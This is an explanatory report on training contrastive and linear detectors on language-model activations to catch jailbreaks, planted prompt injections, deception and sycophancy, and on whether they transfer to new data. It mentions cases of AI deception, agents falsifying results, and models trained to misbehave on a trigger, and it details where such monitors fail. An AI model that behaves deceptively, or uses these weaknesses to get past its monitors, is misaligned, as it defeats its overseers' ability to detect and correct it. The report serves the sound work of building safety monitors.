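# Contrastive detectors on language-model activations: how to train them, and whether they transfer to new tasks

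## What a contrastive detector is and what counts as transfer

A contrastive detector is a classifier that takes as input a large language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. It passes them through a small trained network and flags the text according to where the output falls among those of known examples. The behaviors it targets include complying with harmful requests, following instructions that an attacker has planted in a document, hallucinating and lying. It is named after its training objective, a contrastive loss, which moves examples of the same class closer together and examples of different classes further apart.

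Detectors that read a model's activations are appealing partly because they save money. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second, comparably capable language model check every conversation can double the bill. The activations already exist once the first model has processed the text. But the paper's own classifiers, which informed the ones Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini, use an ordinary classification loss. To justify using a contrastive loss, a detector trained with it has to outperform simpler classifiers that take the same activations, and the harder test is on inputs that no longer resemble the training data.

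### From prompt to verdict

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the activation, or hidden state, and has 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two openly available models. Each activation depends on the tokens before it, so the activation at the end of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt.

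Take the prompt "How to kill a Python process", a harmless question about stopping a program. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, use it to illustrate a test set of innocent prompts with alarming vocabulary. A contrastive detector for harmful requests might handle it like this (the numbers are invented):

1. Llama-3.1-8B processes the prompt. The detector copies the activation at one chosen layer and token, say the last token at a middle layer.
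2. The projection, a network of one or two layers, maps those 4,096 numbers to 128.
3. The detector measures how far the new point lies from two prototypes, the average positions of the harmful and the harmless training examples. The distances come out at 0.3 and 0.7.
4. Subtracting the distance to the harmful prototype from the distance to the harmless one gives a score of 0.4.
5. The developer has set a threshold of 0.2, so the detector flags the prompt, and the system refuses it or sends it to a more expensive check.

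The verdict is wrong, and the word "kill" may well be the reason. Training the detector changes the projection, but the language model's weights stay frozen throughout these steps.

A linear probe uses the same activation without the projection or the prototypes. It scores the activation along a single direction by multiplying each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight and adding the products, then compares the score with a threshold. Alain and Bengio introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network contributes. The weights usually come from logistic regression, which looks for a boundary between the two classes, but they can also be the difference between the two classes' average activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that this difference-in-means probe generalised as well as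 other probing techniques on true and false statements. A contrastive projection therefore has to outperform a probe that requires no optimisation.

The two designs can also compute the same kind of score. If the projection is linear, each class has one prototype, and the detector subtracts one squared Euclidean distance from the other, the score is again a weighted sum of the original 4,096 numbers. Training with the contrastive loss may still produce better weights than logistic regression. Any other advantage has to come from a nonlinear projection, rescaling the vectors, or using several prototypes per class.

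### Three uses of the word "contrastive"

In much of the literature, "contrastive" describes the data. A contrast pair is two inputs that differ in the target property and in as little else as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built their pairs from 306 facts. The instructions in one version of each pair describe the assistant as honest, and those in the other describe it as deceptive. In both versions, the assistant's reply starts with the same fragment, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", which ends before the reply becomes true or false. Bajwa and Poesio fitted logistic regression and difference-in-means probes to activations from the fragment's tokens only, because the word "deceptive" in the instructions would reveal the label.

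Zou, Phan and colleagues had earlier paired prompts in a similar way in *Representation Engineering* (2023) to find linear directions for honesty and other concepts. Marks and Tegmark classify that work as "contrastive". The pairs are contrastive, but the final classifier is an ordinary linear probe, which is the main alternative to a contrastive detector.

Contrast-consistent search needs no labels for which answers are correct. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, paired each yes-no question with both "Yes" and "No". They searched the frozen model's activations for a direction that gives the two answers probabilities that sum to one (consistency) and are not both near 0.5 (confidence). Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly with calibrated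 outputs and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

The weakness of contrast-consistent search is that the two halves of a pair can differ in properties other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied the method and similar ones to politicians' statements. Most of the methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. Contrast-consistent search compares the two halves of each pair, but it never pulls examples of the same class together because it has no class labels.

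A contrastive loss trains a projection using pairs of examples. It takes one labelled example as the anchor, then reduces the anchor's distance to examples of the same class (positive pairs) and increases its distance to examples of the other class (negative pairs). This report is mainly about detectors trained this way. They can also use contrast pairs as data. The honest and deceptive Pluto prompts, for example, would make a hard negative pair because they share nearly every word. A fair comparison with a linear probe therefore keeps the data and activations fixed and changes only the loss. Otherwise, if a contrastive detector trained on careful pairs beats a linear probe trained on careless ones, the difference may be due to the pairs.

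*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) is a borderline case. It uses a contrastive loss and prototypes to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, but it fine-tunes a separate sentence encoder and does not use the protected model's activations. Across 12 transfers from one dataset to another, the prototypes beat a logistic classifier by an average of 1.59 percentage points of accuracy. Both methods used the same contrastively trained encoder, so the comparison supports prototypes over a trained classifier but does not show whether the contrastive loss helps transfer.

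### From image recognition to activations

The loss grew out of metric learning in computer vision, which aimed to learn a space where more similar inputs are closer together. The triplet loss compares an anchor with one positive and one negative, and nearly always needs a careful search for hard negatives to work well. Later self-supervised methods dropped the labels. They treat two altered copies of one photograph as the positive pair and every other image in the batch as a negative, even if it shows the same kind of animal.

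*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) reintroduced labels and treated all images of the same class as positives. The resulting network reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, which was 0.8 points above the previous best for that architecture. It was also more robust to corrupted images than networks trained with the usual loss. Gunel and colleagues applied the method to language models in the same year. According to *Sentence Embeddings using Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021), their fine-tuned models were more robust to noisy training data and improved most clearly when there were few labelled examples.

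These results are encouraging for transfer, but they come from a different setup. Khosla and colleagues trained the whole image network, then discarded the projection and fitted a linear classifier to the layer beneath it. A contrastive detector on activations keeps the language model frozen, trains only the projection, and still uses that projection after training. The loss can therefore reweight and recombine what the activations already contain, but it cannot improve how the language model represents harmfulness or deceit. In vision, improving the network's own representations was a large part of the loss's benefit.

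### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Two measures recur throughout this work. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, one that shows the target behaviour, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is chance. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless examples that the detector flags at a given threshold.

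Suppose a detector scores ten prompts, five of them harmful, and flags those that score above 5.5. The operator then starts putting a long document before each prompt, and every score rises by three.

| Prompt | Score | Flagged? | Score with document | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 10 | yes | 13 | yes |
| Harmful B | 9 | yes | 12 | yes |
| Harmful C | 8 | yes | 11 | yes |
| Harmless A | 7 | yes | 10 | yes |
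| Harmful D | 6 | yes | 9 | yes |
| Harmful E | 5 | no | 8 | yes |
| Harmless B | 4 | no | 7 | yes |
| Harmless C | 3 | no | 6 | yes |
| Harmless D | 2 | no | 5 | no |
| Harmless E | 1 | no | 4 | no |

Five harmful and five harmless prompts make 25 pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in 23 of them, all except Harmless A paired with Harmful D or E, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. The document doesn't change which prompt scores higher in any pair, so the AUROC stays the same, but the FPR rises from one in five to three in five. A developer who looked only at AUROC would report perfect transfer, even though the detector would block most of users' harmless prompts.

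AUROC is still the better measure for comparing methods because, as Bajwa and Poesio note, different probes produce scores on different scales, and no single threshold suits them all. For a deployed detector, the FPR matters at least as much. Harmless prompts usually far outnumber harmful ones, and an FPR of 1% on a million harmless prompts means 10,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore weight false positives most heavily when they choose their thresholds.

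### The steps of transfer

A detector transfers when it keeps working, without retraining, on data that differ in kind from its training data. The wording, dataset, kind of behaviour, harmless data or model can change. Published tests often change several of these at once, which makes a failure hard to diagnose.

A test with new wording changes the phrasing but keeps the meaning. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, phrasing drove the verdicts of an ordinary probe on Llama-3.1-8B. They had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar, for example by changing a request for a bomb recipe into one for a bread recipe. The probe, trained on one set of harmful requests, correctly classified only 20.6% of the harmless rewrites of that set. After GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, keeping the content harmless, the probe classified 96.0% correctly.

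In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, scrambling the word order or translating them. They trained new probes on each altered version, and AUROC fell. Because the probes were new, the drop reflects how much usable signal the activations still hold, and is little evidence about whether a detector trained on the original statements would still work. If the signal has weakened, a better loss on the same activations may not improve detection much.

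When a detector is tested on a new dataset, the behaviour stays the same but the examples come from a different source, so their topics, format or length change. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from Alpaca (harmless) and BeaverTailsEval (harmful). Accuracy was 99.5% on held-out prompts from those two sets and 29.0% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Since every HarmBench prompt is harmful, the lower figure is the share caught at a fixed threshold. It doesn't show whether the scores shifted, as in the table above, or the probe stopped ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. Either way, the probe missed 71% of the harmful requests, which is very poor for a deployed detector. Wang and colleagues also found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% within the original datasets. Surface cues were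 enough to solve the training task, and a detector trained with a contrastive loss can rely on them just as easily.

Marks and Tegmark are more optimistic about transfer to new datasets, at least for simple factual statements and large models. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". A probe fitted to the "larger" statements could therefore score false "smaller" statements as more likely to be true than true ones. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two directions were aligned.

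Testing on a new kind of the same behaviour is a bigger change from the training data. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on the Pluto-style pairs, where an instruction tells the model to deceive, and tested them on 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has its own motive to lie. Both count as deception, but a probe could learn from the training pairs only to detect that the instructions mention deceit. For misuse, Kramár and colleagues trained on direct requests for help with cyberattacks and kept jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks for the final test.

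A detector that catches every attack can still fail on new data by flagging harmless prompts. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested flagged 40% to 80% of the innocent prompts with alarming words, including the Python question. Security work has the same problem because a request to defend a network reads much like a request to attack one. Kramár and colleagues therefore measure false positives separately on ordinary traffic, on harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks, and on long inputs.

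Moving a detector to a new model fails for a more basic reason. The 17th number in one model's activation has no particular relation to the 17th number in another's, even when both vectors have the same length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, therefore replaced the raw numbers with each input's angles to a shared set of example texts, which can be computed separately in each model. Probes trained on those angles in one model and applied unchanged to another kept, on average, at least 85% of their AUROC margin above chance. A contrastive projection takes the same raw coordinates as a standard probe, so it has the same problem whatever its loss. Training a new projection on each model avoids the problem, but it shows that the training method works on several models, not that any one detector transfers.

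## Building the positive and negative pairs

A detector can lower its contrastive loss by using any feature that distinguishes positive pairs from negative ones, even if that feature is unrelated to deception or jailbreaks. The choice of pairs therefore determines which of these shortcuts the detector can learn, and a shortcut that works on every training pair can fail on a new dataset.

### Any two examples with the same label

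The simplest design needs only class labels. Any two examples from the same class form a positive pair, and any two from different classes form a negative pair. Small datasets yield many pairs this way, although all the pairs come from the same few labels. For example, 100 examples with the property and 100 without it give 9,900 positive pairs (100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 from each class) and 100 × 100 = 10,000 negative pairs.

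The number of pairs grows with the square of the dataset's size, so developers usually train on a sample. Qiu and Li drew about 16,000 pairs from each of their datasets to train their text encoder. For one dataset, they had 7,919 labelled prompts from WildGuardMix, which form about 31 million possible pairs, so they used roughly one in 2,000.

Same-label pairs are easy to build, but they rule out almost no shortcuts. Two harmful prompts may share a topic, a source or the word "kill", and the projection can use any of these. Qiu and Li's results on TomGibbs, a set of multi-turn conversations, suggest that theirs did. Their detector, which read all the user's turns so far, flagged none of the 168 completely harmless conversations but 45% of the 160 that had harmless goals and contained toxic vocabulary. The training data came from the same collection and presumably included conversations like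 these, but random sampling gave them no extra weight.

Using same-label examples as positive pairs also pulls each class into a single group, so a request for a bomb recipe and a request for a phishing email have to land close together. Qiu and Li tried clustering the harmful examples automatically and treating those from different clusters as negative pairs. After five rounds the clusters were much better separated, but the prototype detector's AUROC had fallen from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTails, a set of questions with answers, and had barely changed on TomGibbs.

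### Contrast pairs

A detector can't separate the two halves of a contrast pair by anything they share, which can include topic, length and nearly all the wording. In a contrastive loss, the two halves form a negative pair. If the 200 examples above were 100 contrast pairs, only 100 of the 10,000 possible negative pairs would join two halves of the same contrast pair. Random sampling would rarely pick them, so the developer has to put both halves in the same batch deliberately. Whoever writes the pairs also has to avoid unintended differences between the halves, because any that recurs across the pairs predicts the label perfectly.

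Bajwa and Poesio used contrast pairs for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, and what changes within a pair depends on the behaviour. The deception pairs change only the instruction. The high-stakes pairs are meant to separate situations with serious consequences from ordinary ones, but they are loosely matched. In one pair, one user wants help designing a park and the other is worried that a dam might fail. In the sycophancy pairs, a professor states a false belief and the assistant either echoes or corrects it.

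| Behaviour | What differs within a pair | Text the probe reads | Best AUROC, same kind of data | Best AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The instruction | The unfinished reply | 1.000 | 0.992 (AI Liar), 0.706 (Roleplaying) |
| High stakes | The whole request | The whole request | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
| Sycophancy | The reply | The reply | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

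Each figure is the best of five probes on that test, so the table slightly overstates how well the probes perform. The behaviours and tests also differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the three designs.

The two deception results are the most informative. The probes did very well on AI Liar, where, as in the training pairs, the assistant's reply is identical in both halves and only the background in the instructions makes it honest or deceptive. They did poorly on Roleplaying, where both halves share the scenario and only the replies differ. But AI Liar has only 54 examples, and model size may also matter. Bajwa and Poesio note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who devised this kind of pair, reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

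Bajwa and Poesio also tested whether their directions affect the model. They added each direction to the activations while the model ran, a technique called steering, and asked the model whether the transcript showed the behaviour. A score of 1 means that steering moved the model's answer on a negative transcript to its usual answer on a positive one. On AI Liar, difference-in-means had the best AUROC, 0.992, but steering with difference-in-means directions scored at most 0.05. For high-stakes conversations, the corresponding probe had an AUROC of only 0.737, but steering scored 1.34. Near-perfect separation is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found what the model uses to recognise the behaviour. On new data, steering with these two sets of directions hardly changed how deceptive or high-stakes the model's own writing was.

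### Keeping the label out of the text

Label leakage occurs when the text a detector reads reveals the label, as the instructions in the deception pairs would. Bajwa and Poesio use a mask to hide these instructions from the probe, which leaves it 7 of the 56 tokens in their example pair.

Masking removes the label words but not their influence. The activations at "The planet Pluto" differ between the two halves only because the instructions differ. That difference might reflect an intention to deceive, or just the earlier appearance of the word "deceptive". The training pairs can't distinguish these explanations, since both would give an AUROC of 1.000. Roleplaying can distinguish them because both halves have the same instructions, and the best probe's AUROC there was only 0.706.

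The mask should also drop tokens that carry no information about the class. In the high-stakes data, chat-template markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. Bajwa and Poesio removed them because they were the same in both classes and diluted the average.

Leakage can also happen between training and test data. If one half of a contrast pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the detector has already been trained on almost all of the test example. Bajwa and Poesio kept the halves together when they used cross-validation to choose which layer to read. Qiu and Li similarly put all TomGibbs conversations with the same goal into the same split.

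### The wording of the instruction

When contrast pairs differ only in an instruction, what the instruction says matters a lot. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 linear probes for deception on Gemma 2 9B to find out which choices matter. They started from pairs like the Pluto ones, with standard instructions to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, and then varied the instructions, the set of facts, the tokens read and the layer.

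The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend partly on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions but tried only three layers, so the layer had less opportunity to affect AUROC. Still, the gap is so large that rewriting the instructions looks like a better use of effort than collecting more facts.

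Sixteen of the 57 pairs each targeted one type of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Single probe with the best average on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 targeted probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

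The last figure is an upper bound, because it comes from choosing the best probe after seeing the test results. Some of the gain still seems real. A probe chosen on half of a dataset came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On synthetic data made for each type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the top three in only eight.

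The largest improvement came on the known-facts part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The standard probe scored 0.374, which is worse than chance, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to leave out damaging information, but it answers truthfully. The standard probe flagged this answer, while a probe for overt lies didn't. The standard probe also raised many false alarms on fiction.

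Probes trained directly on each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest replies from deceptive ones, at least within each dataset, but the probes trained on instruction pairs learned the wrong part of it. A better training method could improve on them. Rewording the instructions alone can raise AUROC by more than 0.3, so a contrastive detector has to beat a linear probe trained on the same instructions.

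Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should build a separate probe for each type of deception they worry about. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead cites their finding as a reason to use more varied data and more flexible probes, and trains on a wide range of falsehoods to try to cover many types at once. For a contrastive loss, the disagreement is about whether a bluff and a concealment should be a positive pair.

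### Positives from different datasets

Contrast pairs are hard to write for some behaviours, so most training sets combine existing datasets. This creates a problem if each class comes from a different dataset. Suppose that in the earlier example all 100 examples with the property come from dataset A and all 100 without it come from dataset B. There are still 9,900 positive and 10,000 negative pairs, but every positive pair lies within one dataset and every negative pair spans both. The projection can fully minimise the loss just by learning to tell A from B.

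| With the property | Without the property | Positive pairs spanning datasets | Negative pairs within one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from A | 100 from B | 0 | 0 |
| 100 from A | 50 from A, 50 from B | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 50 from A, 50 from B | 50 from A, 50 from B | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If only dataset A contains examples with the property, no sampling rule can pair two such examples from different datasets. The 2,500 positive pairs that span datasets in the second row all consist of examples without the property. The developer can, however, add examples from A that lack the property and draw the negative pairs from within A, where recognising the dataset doesn't help. The third row allows full crossing, in which the developer keeps only the 5,000 positive pairs that span datasets and the 5,000 negative pairs that don't. A detector that treats examples from the same dataset as a positive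 pair then gets every pair wrong.

Real collections are often closer to the first row. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 17 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. Six contained only attacks, five contained only harmless prompts, and two of the six mixed ones were more than 90% attacks. A linear classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. A linear probe for detecting attacks had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin excluded each test dataset from training.

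Single-class datasets make this shortcut easy, but they only partly explain the drop in accuracy. Across five of the mixed datasets, accuracy still fell by 12.5 percentage points when Fomin left the tested dataset out of training.

*Unveil the Mask* (Ogata, Yoshiyama and colleagues, 2026) uses full crossing for a different problem, identifying the person who controls an animated avatar. A model trained on this task could match the avatar's face instead of the person's movements. To prevent this, the researchers built each training batch from several people and several avatars, with one video for every combination. All the positive pairs showed the same person behind different avatars, and each video had negatives with the same avatar and a different person.

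The shortcut mostly disappeared, as a linear classifier could identify the avatar from their video model's embeddings only 2.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% by chance. This can't be attributed entirely to the pairs, because the model also used differences between frames, which removes much of a face's appearance. The classifier identified the avatar about 10% of the time from the embeddings of a second model, which tracked points on the face.

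Crossing a factor keeps a model from relying on that factor, but not on others. The video models had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.83 on avatars from familiar rendering software and about 0.56 on those from unfamiliar software. Ogata and colleagues suspect that the models had partly learned cues specific to the software, which their batches didn't vary in the same way. A jailbreak detector trained on pairs that cross datasets could still depend on the language or the chat format if all the datasets share it.

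Crossing matters to whether a contrastive loss helps transfer because an ordinary classifier has no exact equivalent. If the classes are balanced within each dataset, dataset identity does not help logistic regression. A contrastive loss with crossed pairs also penalises the projection for keeping dataset identity, since that would hold positive pairs apart.

The penalty could also reduce accuracy. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, accuracy on held-out data rose by 21 points for one set of injected instructions and fell by 34 for another, with a small loss overall. Some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to also be evidence of the attack. Fomin tried six other standard remedies, including adversarial training, and none came close to closing the gap. None of the seven was a contrastive loss with crossed pairs, so that approach is still untested.

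How much crossing could help probably depends on the model. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) measured how well a probe trained on attacks from some sources detected attacks from a source it hadn't seen. AUROC was 0.96 on Qwen3.5-9B and 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.74 on Gemma-4-12B. On Gemma, attacks from different sources pointed in scattered directions, a problem that positive pairs from different datasets are meant to fix. In their main comparisons, they scored every dataset's attacks against one shared pool of harmless prompts, so an attack set couldn't get a high AUROC just because its own harmless examples were easy to recognise.

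Some detectors deliberately preserve the dataset information that crossing is meant to remove. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a projection to group examples by dataset and keep the datasets apart, with a separate term that moves harmful and harmless examples apart. The detector can then model each dataset as its own cluster.

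### Hard negatives

None of the designs so far guarantees that training will include harmless prompts with alarming words. If 10 of the 100 harmless examples are like the Python question, they appear in 1,000 of the 10,000 negative pairs, and most of the loss comes from easier comparisons. A developer can sample them more often, for example so that they make up half of each batch's negatives. They belong in positive pairs too, because pairing the Python question with a request for a bread recipe trains the projection to ignore "kill".

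Wang and colleagues used their harmless rewrites only for testing, but the same method could supply training data, with each rewrite and its harmful original forming a hard negative pair. Because GPT-4o would write all the harmless versions and none of the harmful ones, the detector might learn to recognize GPT-4o's style instead of harmfulness. Having GPT-4o paraphrase both halves of each pair would reduce that risk.

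Hard negatives also need their own test, as Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data show. In 29% of the negative examples, the professor is right and the assistant agrees, so a probe can distinguish them from sycophancy only by taking the truth into account. A probe that only detects agreement would rank the other 71% of negatives correctly and tie on these, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. If the arithmetic test has the same mix, the best probe's score of 0.879 is barely better. On the training topics the best score was 0.976, so there the probe was probably detecting more than agreement. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check how well the probes separate sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement, which would show whether the probes detect more than agreement.

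### Wrong labels

Pairing examples multiplies labelling errors. A single mislabelled example among the 200 makes all 199 of its pairs wrong. The loss pulls it towards the 99 other examples that share its wrong label and pushes it away from the 100 it belongs with. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 18% of the pairs are wrong. When both examples in a pair are mislabelled, the errors cancel. Searching for hard negatives makes the problem worse because it selects examples that are similar but labelled differently, such as a harmful prompt mislabelled as harmless and a correctly labelled harmful one.

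A label can also be correct for a whole exchange but wrong for part of it. In BeaverTails, the label applies to a question together with its answer, so the same question can be labeled safe with one answer and unsafe with another. Qiu and Li therefore gave their encoder both the question and the answer. A detector that read activations from the question alone would get identical inputs with opposite labels, which no projection could separate.

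With instruction pairs, the label describes what the model was told to do. If the model was told to deceive and then read a true fact about Pluto, the example is labeled deceptive, even though reading the fact may not have involved any intent to deceive.

### The model's own text and inserted text

In most contrast pairs for deception, the researchers write the reply and insert it into the conversation as if the model had produced it. This lets them use the same reply in both examples of a pair, and they don't have to wait for the model to lie. However, the activations then come from the model processing a reply it didn't generate.

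A probe can still detect deception in text that another model wrote. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained linear probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on real Gemini transcripts. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. GLM hadn't falsified anything, so the probe must have been detecting signs of deception in the text. That is useful for auditing transcripts, but it doesn't show that the same probe would detect a model's own intention to deceive before it shows in the text.

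Mixing the two sources creates another shortcut. *testing few shot coup probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes probes for models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. One probe learned from 313 harmless replies by the model, 308 inserted malicious replies and 5 malicious replies by the model. In that mixture, knowing whether the model wrote a reply is enough to predict nearly every label. A probe trained on only five harmless and five malicious replies, all by the model, did better when the probes read only the first five tokens of each reply. When the probes averaged over the whole reply, training with inserted malicious examples was enough to detect the same trigger perfectly.

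It is safest to take both classes from the same author. Lie detectors trained on the model's own lies do this, and their training data is closer to deployment, but someone has to elicit the lies and check that the model knew the truth.

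## Choosing the layer, the token and the model to read

Even with well-built pairs, a detector will work poorly if it reads an activation that carries almost no information about the behaviour. A 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations in a 32-layer model, and most detectors use one of them or an average of several. The developer also has to decide whether to take activations from the monitored model or a separate one.

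*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* introduces a jailbreak detector, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), and reports experiments on the choice of layer, token and model. RCS monitors models that accept images as well as text, mainly LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers).

### Ranking the layers

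RCS ranks the layers on SGXSTest before it trains a detector. SGXSTest has 100 contrast pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe prompt. Hua and colleagues give the example of a question about how to "snipe the best deals" on a shopping site, paired with one about how to "snipe someone" there.

For each layer, they take the last-token activations of all 200 prompts and compute three measures:

- The margin is the width of the gap around the best linear boundary between the classes.
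- The silhouette score compares a prompt's average distance to its own class, *a*, with its average distance to the other class, *b*. It equals (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all prompts.
- The class ratio is the distance between the two class means, divided by the average distance between prompts of the same class.

Suppose each activation were a single number, with safe prompts at 1 and 3 and unsafe ones at 7 and 9. The margin, from 3 to 7, is 4. The prompt at 1 is 2 away from the other safe prompt and on average 7 away from the unsafe ones, so its silhouette score is (7 − 2)/7, or 0.71. The average score over the four prompts is 0.66. The class means are 6 apart and prompts of the same class are 2 apart, so the class ratio is 3.

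Doubling every number in the activations would double the margin but leave the other two measures unchanged, so the margin partly reflects the size of the activations, which usually grows with depth. The margin is still more informative than checking whether a linear boundary exists, because a linear boundary can nearly always separate 200 prompts when each activation has 4,096 numbers.

RCS combines the three measures into one score per layer. For each measure, it subtracts the median across layers, divides by the interquartile range, and maps the result to between 0 and 1. It then averages the three results, so a layer at the median on every measure scores 0.5. On LLaVA, layers 16, 15 and 14 scored highest, at 0.799, 0.789 and 0.780. Ranking the layers takes less than five minutes on one GPU.

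Across the layers of LLaVA and Qwen, these scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the performance of the finished detectors. The ranking is therefore good at avoiding poor layers, but it is less reliable for choosing among good ones. When Hua and colleagues repeated it on LLaVA with other prompts, the order changed:

| Prompts used for the ranking | Correlation with the SGXSTest scores | Top three layers |
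|---|---|---|
| SGXSTest pairs | – | 16, 15, 14 |
| XSTest, another hand-written set | 0.98 | 18, 16, 17 |
| RCS's own training data, unpaired | 0.82 | 17, 18, 16 |
| Random harmless and harmful prompts | 0.73 | 20, 17, 19 |
| Harmful prompts, each with the most similar harmless one | 0.54 | 17, 16, 20 |

Layer 17 ranked first when scored with RCS's unpaired training data, and RCS had a slightly higher AUROC there than at layer 16. So careful pairing seems to matter less for choosing a layer than for training. The pairs in the last row, matched automatically by a sentence encoder, gave the scores that differed most from the original ones, but they still pointed to the same region of the model.

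The margin rewards layers where a linear boundary works well, so the chosen layers should suit a linear probe too.

### Why the middle layers won

Hua and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly encode low-level features of the text and image, while late layers specialise in predicting the next token and may discard information about safety. Early layers may also be weak because the detector reads the last token. If every prompt ends with the same chat-template marker, that token starts out identical, and information about the request has to reach it through several layers of attention. The experiments don't test either explanation.

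"Middle" is also a loose description. The best layers were about halfway through LLaVA but about three-quarters of the way through Qwen, at layers 20 to 22. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, found even more variation with a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections that uses no contrastive training. At each layer in a range, their detector finds the training examples nearest to the new activation and computes the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over the range. They tried seven ranges and kept the one that missed the fewest attacks on validation data, subject to a limit on false positives:

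| Model | Number of layers | Range for text | Range for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 0–16 | 17–33 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 32 | 0–15 | 8–15 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 24 | 12–23 | 18–23 |

On Gemma-3, layers in the first half of the model worked best for text, and layers in the second half worked best for images. A single middle layer would have been a compromise for both.

Tuning the range to each model doesn't always help on new data. Azov and colleagues compared tuned ranges with ranges shared across models. The tuned version, which also adjusted two other settings, did better in four of six cases. It did worse overall on Phi-3.5 with images, where missed attacks fell from 2.5% to none but the false positive rate rose from zero to 10.7%.

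Another option is to fix the depth in advance, as the untuned version of the hallucination detector in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) does by reading the layer at 0.6 of the model's depth. This rules out fitting the layer to one dataset, but for Gemma-3 with text, 0.6 would fall outside the range that Azov and colleagues selected.

### The last token or an average

RCS reads the last token, the only one whose activation can reflect the whole prompt. The probe in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) likewise reads a token that follows the marker for the assistant's turn, before the model generates anything. That token's position depends on the model's chat template, so code written for one model can read the wrong token in another.

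Hua and colleagues compared token choices on LLaVA by changing only the tokens that RCS reads. With the last token, AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.986, depending on the layer and scoring rule. Averaging the last five tokens gave 0.894 to 0.925, and averaging all tokens gave 0.727 to 0.756. These figures also measure transfer, because most of the test prompts came from datasets not used in training and the image attacks included a type held out from training.

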